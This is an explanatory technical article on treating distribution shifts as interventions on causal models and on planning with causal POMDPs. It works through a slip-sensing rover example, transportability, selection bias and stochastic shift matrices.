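# Distribution shifts as interventions on a causal model, and planning when the shift is unknown

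## What are distribution shifts, causal models and planning under uncertainty?

An agent that plans ahead, whether a robot, a program or a person, relies on a model that describes how its environment responds to each action and what the agent will then observe. The model is usually based on one place and period. A distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution that generates what the agent encounters. After a shift, the model may be wrong, and a plan that was optimal before may fail.

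One way to handle a distribution shift is to describe it as an intervention on part of a causal model and then plan with the altered model. Causal models describe how a system behaves when something alters one of its parts. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) describe how to act step by step when the agent sees only part of the situation. *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) combines the two for environments that have changed, including cases where the agent does not know how they have changed. Its motivating example is a delivery rover that has a model from one setting but works in another, where friction, visibility or mechanical stress differ.

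A simplified version of that rover, with invented numbers, illustrates the definitions. At each step, the rover either drives on a slope or stays parked. While it drives, its wheels slip with probability 0.2, independently at each step. While parked, it never slips. The rover can't observe slips directly and has only a slip sensor, which gives a positive reading with probability 0.9 if there is a slip and 0.1 (the false-alarm rate) if there is none.

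### Mechanisms and causal graphs

A mechanism is the conditional distribution of one variable given its direct causes. The rover model has two mechanisms, the probability of a slip given the action and the probability of a positive reading given slip or no slip. Schölkopf, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, add the principle that no mechanism gives information about another or influences it. For the rover, knowing how slippery the slope is gives no information about the sensor's quality, and replacing the sensor does not change the slope.

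Mechanisms fit together in a graph. A Bayesian network consists of a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run between variables and never form a loop, and a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The joint distribution is the product of these pieces:

P(v) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i)

Here v is a full list of values, v_i is the value of the i-th variable, and pa_i is the list of its parents' values. While the rover drives, the product has two factors, P(slip) and P(reading | slip). The joint probability of a slip and a positive reading is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and that of a slip and a negative reading is 0.02. The joint probability of no slip and a positive reading is 0.08, and that of no slip and a negative reading is 0.72.

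Nothing so far makes the network causal. Reversing the arrow so that it runs from the reading to the slip gives the same four probabilities from different factors: a positive reading with probability 0.26, a slip with probability about 0.69 given a positive reading, and a slip with probability about 0.03 given a negative one. Data from ordinary driving fit both graphs equally well. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the general point that the independencies a factorisation implies can be tested, but passing the test does not guarantee that the factorisation will stay valid once someone controls one of the variables.

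Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases is not enough to determine whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Probability theory has no rule for how one property of a distribution should change when another property is changed. That information must come from causal assumptions about which relationships stay the same when conditions change, and Pearl holds that only experimental control can verify these assumptions.

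### Intervening and conditioning

A hard intervention forces a variable to a fixed value, whatever its causes. The usual notation is do(X = x). In the definition that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use, a Bayesian network is causal if the result of every hard intervention follows from the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), with the product running only over variables outside X, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0.

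Forcing a variable to take a value removes its factor from the joint distribution, because its causes no longer affect its value. The other factors stay unchanged. A causal Bayesian network therefore specifies both a joint distribution and what would happen under every possible intervention.

Suppose the rover is driving and its sensor reads positive. The probability of a slip, given that reading, is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. Now suppose a technician jams the sensor so that it always reads positive. This removes the factor for the reading but leaves the factor for the slip, so the probability of a slip is 0.2, because the jammed sensor's reading is not evidence about the wheels. The graph with the reversed arrow would still give 0.69, which would mean that jamming the sensor makes the wheels slip. This false prediction rules out the graph as a causal model, even though it fits the driving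 data perfectly.

*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes observing as passively filtering samples from an existing distribution, and intervening as changing the mechanisms so that they generate a new distribution. In 1,000 steps of driving, the rover's sensor should give about 260 positive readings, 180 of them with a slip. Conditioning on a positive reading keeps only those 260 steps. Jamming the sensor makes all 1,000 readings positive, and about 200 of those steps have a slip.

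The two operations agree for a variable without parents, because it has no causes to cut off. They can differ when two variables share a cause. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) defines the effect of T on Y as confounded whenever p(y | t) differs from p(y | do(T = t)). For example, if a garden sprinkler's controller waters mainly in the dry months, a running sprinkler is a sign that rain is unlikely, but switching the sprinkler on by hand does not change the chance of rain.

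Most changes in an environment are less drastic than a jammed sensor. A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another one. In the notation of Richens and Everitt, it replaces P(V_i | Pa_i) with a new distribution P′(V_i | Pa_i*), which may have a different set of parents as long as the graph still has no loops. A hard intervention is the extreme case, where the new mechanism does not depend on any parents and gives one value probability 1. Other soft interventions leave the influence of the causes in place.

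*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates this with a coin and a die. The coin determines which die is thrown, a six-sided one for heads or a twelve-sided one for tails. The intervention adds one to every result, except that a twelve becomes a one. The chance of a four is then the old chance of a three, which is 1/12 after tails and 1/8 overall. The result still depends on the coin, although the mechanism that produces the result has changed. The 2026 paper describes shifts with a related family, stochastic shift interventions, which remap a variable's values at random.

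### Acting with a partial view

The causal model so far has no goals and no decisions. The standard framework for those is the POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of ending in state s′ after action a in state s;
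- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set of observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The next state depends only on the current state and the action (the Markov property). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

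b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each possible new state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts with probability 1/3 of being on each of the other squares. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west; a move into a wall leaves it in place. After one attempt, the probabilities are about 0.067 for the first square, 0.3 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for the fourth. The robot does not observe the goal, so the goal's probability drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives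 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not observe the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The robot now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though it has seen the same thing at every step.

Tracking the rover's slips takes less memory, because whether it slips at one step doesn't depend on the step before. The slip probability starts at 0.2 at every driving step, and a positive reading raises it to 0.69. This is the same conditioning calculation as before, and a belief update applies it at each step.

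A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting on the most probable state alone does not always work well, since a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark first. The framework has no separate category for actions that gather information. Every action can both change the state and provide information, and an optimal policy accounts for both effects.

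The belief is enough to act on because it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the current belief is known, earlier actions and observations give no further information about the current state. This holds only if the transition model T and the observation model O are correct. A distribution shift makes at least one of them wrong, and the same update rule then produces inaccurate beliefs even when the observations are good.

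### The causal POMDP

In a plain POMDP, each state is an item on a list, so the model can't express that one part of the environment has changed while the rest has not. Factored POMDPs break the state into variables. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* (Boutilier and Poole, 1996) uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Five yes-or-no facts describe its situation: whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether it has coffee and whether the user wants some. These give 32 states, so each action needs a table of 1,024 transition probabilities, and each further fact doubles the number of states. A network with one layer of variables before the action and one after it is far smaller than the full table. For instance, whether the robot is wet after its trip depends on three of the facts,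 so that variable needs a table of only eight rows.

A causal POMDP is a factored POMDP whose arrows stand for causal relationships. Ceriscioli and Mohan define it as a tuple (V, A, T, R, V_o, O, γ), where V = (V_1, …, V_n) is an ordered set of state variables, V_o the observable variables, and the other symbols have their usual meaning. The transition function is a product with one factor per variable:

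T(v, a, v′) = ∏ T_i(v′_i | a, pa(v′_i))

The parents of a variable at the new step can be variables from the previous step or variables earlier in the ordering at the new step. Each factor T_i is a mechanism. A soft intervention on one variable changes the transition function by replacing that variable's factor and keeping the others.

This definition is based on a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. The diagram repeats at every time step, with one decision and one reward each time. If the mechanisms stay the same over time, two consecutive steps are enough to represent the whole process. But the mechanisms can change. In a farming example from the 2025 workshop paper by the same authors, irrigation raises soil moisture in the dry season but has almost no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already full of water.

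An agent's own action is also an intervention, which *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) models as acting on a special variable that represents the action. The agent does not choose the interventions that represent distribution shifts, and these act on the environment's variables instead.

Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observable variables are state variables, and note that this does not reduce the framework's expressive power. The observation function then gives an observation probability 1 if it matches the state and 0 if it does not. The transition function therefore models all of a sensor's unreliability, through the mechanism that produces its reading.

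For the rover, V consists of slip and reading, and only the reading is observable:

T(slip′, reading′ | a) = P(slip′ | a) · P(reading′ | slip′)

In an ordinary POMDP with slip as the only state variable, the sensor's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be in O. Here they are in T, and the belief update still gives 0.69 after a positive reading. Putting them in T lets us treat faults uniformly, because a worse sensor and a more slippery slope each change one mechanism in the same product.

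### Two candidate shifts for the rover

Ceriscioli and Mohan use "domain" to mean the environment under one shift, including the case of no shift. The shift set Σ contains all the shifts the agent considers possible. Rewards stay the same under every shift. Richens and Everitt also distinguish domain shifts, which change the environment, from task shifts, which change the objective.

The rover's shift set has three members: no shift, a wheel shift and a sensor shift. The wheel shift, which worn tyres or wet ground could cause, raises the probability of slipping while driving from 0.2 to 0.7. The sensor shift raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.6, perhaps because a loose mounting rattles. Each of these two shifts is a soft intervention on a single mechanism, and the domain stays the same for the whole run. A parked rover never slips in any of the three domains. If the domain is unknown,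 the rover's belief has to cover the shift as well as the state.

| Domain | Slip while driving | Positive reading if slip | Positive reading if no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wheel shift | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sensor shift | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The chance of a positive reading while driving is the chance of a slip that the sensor detects plus the chance of a false alarm:

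- no shift: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- wheel shift: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66
- sensor shift: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

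## Why treat a changed environment as an intervention?

In the causal model of the rover, the wheel shift and the sensor shift each change a single number. In the model with the reversed arrow, which runs from the reading to the slip, each shift changes all three numbers:

| Domain | Positive reading | Slip if reading positive | Slip if reading negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
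| Wheel shift | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Sensor shift | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

An agent with the reversed model would have to re-estimate everything once its tyres wore down, even though its sensor worked as before. Treating a changed environment as an intervention means assuming that the environment consists of separable mechanisms and that a shift changes only a few of them.

### Mechanisms that change separately

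*Towards Causal Representation Learning* traces this assumption to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in the 1940s that changing one equation of a model leaves the others unchanged. It also cites Herbert Simon's criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) states the assumption for one cause C and one effect E. It holds that a change in P(C) is no reason to think that the mechanism P(E | C) has changed too, or the reverse. The paper's example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. The basic machinery may have stayed the same through evolution while genomes diverged, so a causal model of splicing might carry over from one species to another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* uses the example of weather stations in Austria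 and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but temperature should depend on altitude in nearly the same way in both. A model that factors into P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) can therefore keep its second factor when applied to the other country, while a model that factors into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) would need new estimates of both.

Whether an agent can keep using a predictor after a shift depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the agent predicts an effect from its cause and some causes become more frequent, the mechanism still holds, and so does the conditional distribution of the effect given the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues add that a predictor fitted to limited data may still need adjusting, because it may be inaccurate for inputs that used to be rare.

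Predicting a cause from its effect is different, because the prediction depends on how common the cause is. A program that reads handwritten digits predicts a cause, since the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. If sevens become more common, people still draw them the same way, but an ambiguous image is more likely to show a 7. Bayes' rule gives the new probability from the old mechanism and the new frequency. After a wheel shift, the rover can use the same rule. It changes the probability of a slip from 0.2 to 0.7 and keeps the sensor's probabilities of a positive reading, 0.9 with a slip and 0.1 without. The probability of a slip after a positive reading is then 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95.

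Semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and additional inputs without labels, provides some evidence that mechanisms are independent. If they are, the unlabelled inputs should not help when the input is the cause, because its distribution contains no information about the mechanism, but they may help when the input is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with results from three other studies and found support for it, and the review *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for language processing. This evidence concerns whether one distribution contains information about another, so it doesn't show how many mechanisms change when an environment does.

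*Towards Causal Representation Learning* states the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution tend to be local in the causal factorisation and usually do not affect all its factors at once. This does not follow from the mechanisms being independent. A rover that goes from a city to a desert may meet new ground, light and temperatures all at once, even if each could have changed alone.

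### Why some intervention always fits

We can describe almost any shift as an intervention. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that a stochastic shift intervention can turn a variable's conditional distribution into any target distribution. If every mechanism may change, the rover's model can reproduce any joint distribution of slips and readings, because every such distribution factors into P(slip) and P(reading | slip). But a description that fits every possible change gives the agent no reason to keep any part of its old model.

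Treating a shift as an intervention makes a testable claim only if it limits how many mechanisms change. Suppose technicians inspect the rover after a shift and find a slip probability of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. No change to a single mechanism produces both numbers, so this finding would refute the claim that only one mechanism changed. If the claim is true, then once the rover knows that the slip probability has changed, it can keep using its sensor model without testing it.

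Because learning is known to be impossible under arbitrary changes, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, assume that a shift changes a small number of mechanisms, and they use this assumption to find the causal graph. In the rover example, each shift changes one mechanism in the causal graph but two in the reversed graph, so comparing several domains gives a reason to prefer the causal graph. Perry and colleagues prove that their score identifies the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds, but this proof is not evidence that shifts are sparse.

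How much the hypothesis rules out depends on its wording. With ten mechanisms, there are 1,024 possible sets of changed mechanisms, including the empty set. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes a sparse shift as a change in a strict subset of the mechanisms, which rules out only the set of all ten. A limit of two changed mechanisms leaves 56 sets, and a limit of one leaves 11. The 2021 formulation uses "tend to" and "usually" and gives no number. Whoever builds an agent's shift set has to choose a limit, and that choice is a substantive claim about the environment.

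### What the factorisation saves

Ten binary variables have 1,024 joint states. An unstructured transition table has a row for each current state, and each row has 1,023 free numbers because its 1,024 probabilities must add up to one. That makes 1,047,552 free numbers for each action. If each variable instead has two parents, its mechanism needs one probability for each of the four combinations of their values, so the ten mechanisms have 40 free numbers in total.

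A shift in one mechanism then changes at most four numbers. If the agent can observe the variables involved, it can estimate each number with a standard error of at most 0.05 from 100 observations of each parent combination. In the unstructured table, the same shift can alter more than a million entries, because every entry is a product of ten factors, one of which has changed. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* describes being able to adapt only parts of the model as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling.

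The drop from a million numbers to 40 comes from each variable having few parents, and a non-causal factorisation can be equally compact. The rover's reversed model, for example, has three numbers, just like the causal one. The further drop from 40 to four depends on the causal direction, which keeps a shift inside one small table. Both reductions shrink as the graph gets denser, because each extra binary parent doubles the size of a mechanism's table.

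### Marking where two environments differ

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) introduced a notation for showing which mechanisms may differ between two environments. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, labelled S. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the environments. The mechanism can differ in structure as well as in numbers, since an S node can switch off a parent's influence.

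Variables without an S node make transfer possible, because leaving out the node means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments. If every variable has an S node, we have no reason to believe that the environments share any mechanism, and no conclusion carries over, which is the graphical form of the "some intervention always fits" problem.

Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a clinical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect of the treatment at each age is the same in both cities, then

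P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the star marks New York. Suppose treated patients recover with probability 0.8 if they are young and 0.5 if they are old. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the overall recovery rate there is 0.74. If half of New Yorkers are young, the formula predicts 0.65. Since we know the recovery rate for each group from the experiment, the only data we need from New York is its age distribution.

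Suppose that neither city recorded age, only language skill, which depends on age but has no effect on recovery. Average skill differs between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, while the age distributions are the same, the Los Angeles figure of 0.74 applies unchanged, but if the cities differ in age, it doesn't. The right formula therefore depends on which mechanism differs, and the longer paper, *External Validity* (2015), points out that we cannot tell this from the observed distributions when age is unmeasured.

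The rover has the same problem. In its selection diagram, the wheel shift is an S node pointing to the slip, and the sensor shift is an S node pointing to the reading. Both shifts produce the same rate of positive readings while driving, but they change what a positive reading means in opposite ways.

### Do causal models adapt faster?

If a shift changes few mechanisms, a learner with the right causal model might recover from it sooner than one with the wrong model. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) examines this conjecture for a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values. It compares a causal model, which factors into P(X) and P(Y | X), with a reversed one, which factors into P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both models start with a perfect fit to the old distribution. After an intervention, they receive new samples one at a time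 and are updated by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each sample to make such samples more probable.

The usual argument is that the causal model has fewer parameters to change. Le Priol and colleagues consider this incomplete, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters must be updated. In their analysis, the important quantity is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best parameters after the shift.

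For an intervention on the cause, the analysis supports the conjecture. Only the K parameters of P(X) have to change in the causal model, while K² + K parameters have to change in the reversed model. The reversed model's squared distance is provably at least K times as large.

An intervention on the effect, Y, can leave the causal model farther from the new distribution than the reversed model. In their setting, such an intervention gives Y a new distribution that no longer depends on X. The causal model stores K distributions of Y, one for each value of X, and must move all of them to the new distribution. The reversed model moves its single distribution of Y once. It must also move its K distributions of X given Y, but only to the old distribution of X, however extreme the new distribution of Y is. The causal model therefore has to move farther if Y changes a lot.

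Simulations with K = 20 and 100 random starting distributions were consistent with this. The causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The gap was wider for interventions on the cause, so the causal model was still faster when the two kinds of intervention were averaged with equal weight. Le Priol and colleagues then used starting distributions that contain no statistical clue to the causal direction. With these, the causal model was only slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after interventions on the effect.

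These results refute the general claim that causal models adapt fastest. They are less damaging to the case for planning with interventions, because the learners in the experiments had no information about which mechanism had changed and adjusted all their parameters at once. An agent with a list of candidate shifts can replace one mechanism and leave the others alone. Its advantage depends on whether the list is right and whether the agent can identify which shift occurred.

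### What happens with real data

Much of the empirical work concerns prediction, where the common advice has been to use only the target's causes as inputs. Theory supports this advice if the inputs include all the target's direct causes and the target's own mechanism stays the same. A predictor based on the causes then has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

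Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the advice on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to sort the features. For diabetes, for example, they classed education and former smoking as causal and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can also raise weight. They then trained a range of models on each set of features and tested them on unseen domains, such as other racial groups in the diabetes task.

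In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and new domains, within error bars. In seven tasks, models that used only causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the target, and in all five, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Specialized causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest that data of this kind seldom meet its assumptions.

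The rover example shows how far this result applies to planning. In the rover's model, the action is the only cause of a slip, and the reading is an effect. A predictor that uses only causes always predicts "no slip" while driving, because the probability of a slip is 0.2 before the shift. A predictor that also uses the reading predicts a slip whenever the reading is positive. The table gives the share of correct predictions while driving. Its last column is for a predictor that is given the shift and updates the mechanism that changed.

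| Domain | Causes only | Reading, old model | Reading, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wheel shift | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensor shift | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The predictor limited to causes beats the old model only when the sensor changes. It does very badly under the wheel shift because the target's own mechanism has changed. The updated model is at least as good as either in every row. A causal POMDP works like the model in the last column, using effects as evidence about their causes. Nastl and Hardt's result is evidence against discarding non-causal features, which such an agent has no reason to do. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that the relationship between recorded causes and a target stays fixed across domains. A planner does make that assumption for every mechanism it treats as unchanged.

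Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) address this second point in their reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many of the features labelled causal had the largest changes in their relationship to the target, while many of those labelled non-causal hardly changed. They conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the target. Either explanation leaves the theory intact, but if experts who consult the literature cannot identify the stable mechanisms in well-studied survey data, the designer of an agent may not be able to either.

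Machlanski and colleagues also built a synthetic case in which a model using only causal features can predict better than one using all features. The target is y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they label non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features is better if s stays at 1 in the test data, but the causal model is better if s becomes −1. Since the formula generates y from r as well as x, the example mainly shows that unstable features are harmful, whatever their causal status. Similarly, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) conclude in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset is a useful test of causal methods only if its non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to noise.

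*On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 60,000 configurations of learning methods. The most common shifts were in P(Y | X), the distribution of the target given the features, although machine-learning research has focused on shifts in P(X). Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

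This finding makes one explanation of the 16 tasks less likely. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the domains may be reweightings of one another, so that the best predictor in one is the best in all. This explanation works if the domains differ only in how often each combination of features occurs, which is a shift in P(X) alone.

A shift in P(Y | X) is not enough to tell us how many mechanisms changed. The target's mechanism may be different, or an unrecorded cause may be more common in the new domain. If the features are effects of the target, a change in how common the target is will also shift P(Y | X). For example, the rover's wheel shift makes slips more common, which raises the probability of a slip given a positive reading from 0.69 to 0.95 even though the sensor is unchanged. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Nastl and Hardt counted changed mechanisms, so their data do not test sparsity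 directly.

The case for separable mechanisms is stronger for machines than for societies. Engineers can replace a rover's tyres without changing its sensor, so they have direct evidence that the two can change independently. We have no comparable evidence for a causal model of income or voting. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists generally don't expect causal relationships to be universal, and cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

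### Selection of cases

Some changes in data come from which records are kept, not from a changed mechanism. Suppose the rover's log keeps every driving step with a positive reading, but only one in four of the others, to save memory. Out of 1,000 steps, the log contains 180 with a slip and a positive reading, 5 with a slip and a negative reading, 80 with no slip and a positive reading, and 180 with no slip and a negative reading. Someone who estimates the mechanisms from these 445 entries gets a slip probability of 0.42, a detection rate of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31. All three estimates are wrong, even though the wheels and the sensor work as before.

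This is selection, which in causal terms is conditioning, not an intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues, citing work by Amos Storkey, note that selecting data by a common effect of C and E, or by an effect of E, changes both P(C) and P(E | C). The rover's log is selected by the reading, which distorts both mechanisms.

Selection can also create dependence between unrelated causes, which *External Validity* illustrates with two coins. If someone reports only the throws with at least one tail, a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other. Changing the coins separately could not produce this pattern, because coins with altered biases are still independent. An intervention could reproduce it only by adding an arrow between the coins, which would misrepresent how they work.

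Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw selection differently. Arrows run from the S nodes to the variables in a diagram for environments that differ, but from the variables to S when S stands for whether a case enters the data. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias In Causal Inference*, warn that randomized experiments can neither remove nor detect selection bias, because randomization determines which treatment a case receives but not whether the case ends up in the data. They give graphical and algebraic methods that reduce the bias and sometimes eliminate it.

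For an agent that observes every step of its own run, selection is mainly a problem in the data used to build its original model. It can also arise from how the agent's tasks are assigned. If dispatchers start sending the rover only to addresses that human couriers have refused, steep paths and poor lighting may occur together more often than before, although neither causes the other.

### Changed objectives

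A new objective also doesn't fit this framework, but for a different reason. Ceriscioli and Mohan keep rewards the same under every shift. Suppose the delivery company decides that a damaged parcel is now worse than a late one. The wheels slip as often as before and the sensor is just as reliable, so the rover's beliefs remain accurate, but its plan may be wrong. The rover can't detect the problem from further slip sensor readings, because their distribution has not changed.

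A designer can represent some changes of objective within the framework. The reward function may depend on any state variable, so one of them can represent the current objective, and a new objective is then a change in that variable. The designer has to list the possible objectives in advance. The agent can learn which one applies only if something it observes depends on the objective, such as a message from the dispatcher.

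## How is a shift written down, and what can each form express?

To add a shift to the shift set, a designer has to write a rule that turns a variable's old mechanism into a new one. The narrowest rules fix the variable's value, and the widest replace its mechanism with any other. Rules that remap the variable's values fall in between, and some of these cannot express the rover's wheel shift.

In the formulas below, X is the variable whose mechanism changes, x_1 to x_m are its possible values, and pa stands for the values of its parents.

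### Fixing and remapping values

A hard intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant:

P(x | pa; do(X = x*)) = 1 if x = x*, otherwise 0

This can describe a jammed sensor, but neither of the rover's two shifts, because both leave some randomness in place.

A local intervention applies a fixed map f to the variable's own value:

P(x | pa; σ) = Σ P(x′ | pa), with the sum running over all x′ for which f(x′) = x

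The examples that Richens and Everitt give are constant maps, which are the hard interventions; translations, such as moving an object in an image by a fixed distance; and logical NOT, which swaps true and false. A variable with two values has only four such maps. For the rover's slip sensor, they give these results:

| Map | Positive reading if slip | Positive reading if no slip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reading | 0.9 | 0.1 |
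| Always positive | 1 | 1 |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 |
| Swap positive and negative | 0.1 | 0.9 |

None of these maps produces the sensor shift, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.6, because a map can move all the probability of one value to another but can't divide it. In their 2025 workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that, for the same reason, no local intervention can turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one.

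A mixture of interventions removes this limit by choosing among them at random, using σ_k with probability w_k:

P(v | σ*) = Σ_k w_k P(v | σ_k)

Forcing the coin to heads with probability 2/3 and to tails with probability 1/3 gives a coin with those odds. Similarly, adding random noise to a continuous measurement is a mixture of translations.

The sensor shift is also a mixture. It keeps the reading with probability 0.375, forces a positive one with probability 0.5625 and forces a negative one with probability 0.0625. The detection rate is then 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.5625 = 0.9, and the false-alarm rate is 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.5625 = 0.6. The forced negatives keep the detection rate at 0.9. They are needed because a remapping depends only on the reading, so extra positives also turn some missed slips into detections. If the rattle only added positives, it would have to convert 5/9 of the negative readings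 to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.6, and the detection rate would rise to about 0.96.

How often the random choice happens matters to a planner. If it happens at every step, the mixture is a single shift with a noisy sensor. If it happens once per run, the sensor has a 56% chance of being stuck on positive for the whole run. Any single reading has the same distribution in both cases, but a long series of readings does not. The once-per-run version is a set of three candidate shifts with a belief about which one is true.

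### Stochastic shift interventions

Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the shifts in their causal POMDP with a matrix. A stochastic shift intervention has an m × m matrix A whose entry a_ij is the probability that the value x_i becomes x_j. The entries are not negative, and each row sums to one. The new mechanism is

P(X = x_j | pa; σ) = Σ_i a_ij P(X = x_i | pa)

Their example is a variable that takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. The shift leaves 1 and 2 alone and turns 3 into 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each:

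| Old value | Becomes 1 | Becomes 2 | Becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The new probability of the value 1 is 1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The value 2 also has probability 1/2, and 3 never occurs.

The same shift is a mixture of two local interventions, each with weight 1/2. One maps 3 to 1, the other maps 3 to 2, and both leave 1 and 2 unchanged. Every such matrix can be written as a mixture in this way, so for a single variable, stochastic shift interventions are exactly the mixtures of deterministic remappings.

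To go from a mixture to a matrix, we set a_ij to the total weight of the maps that send x_i to x_j. Every map sends x_i somewhere, so each row sums to one. To go from a matrix to a mixture, we independently draw a new value for each x_i, using the probabilities in row i. The draws define a map f, whose probability is the product of the entries a_ij for which f(x_i) = x_j. Over all maps, these products sum to one, and the maps that send x_i to x_j have total weight a_ij.

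*Centrosymmetric Stochastic Matrices* (2019) gives another proof that the matrix can be written as a mixture of deterministic remappings. The proof subtracts a multiple of one remapping from the matrix, rescales the rest so that its rows sum to one again, and repeats. Each round leaves fewer nonzero entries, so the process ends with a single remapping.

*An Algebraic Representation Theorem for Linear GENEOs in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the mixture is generally not unique. The sensor shift can also be written as a mixture that never forces a negative reading: keep the reading with probability 0.4375, force a positive with probability 0.5 and swap with probability 0.0625. Both mixtures give the same matrix, so a planner has no reason to distinguish them. Different matrices can also turn a given old distribution into the same new one, which makes it harder to identify a shift from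 data.

The equivalence holds only for one variable at a time. For example, a mixture can set two unconnected variables both to 1 with probability 1/2 and both to 0 otherwise, which makes them always equal. Separate matrices for the two variables can't do this, because they leave the variables independent.

### General soft interventions and the graph

A general soft intervention can use any new conditional distribution, with a new set of parents pa* if necessary:

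P(x | pa*; σ) = P′(x | pa*)

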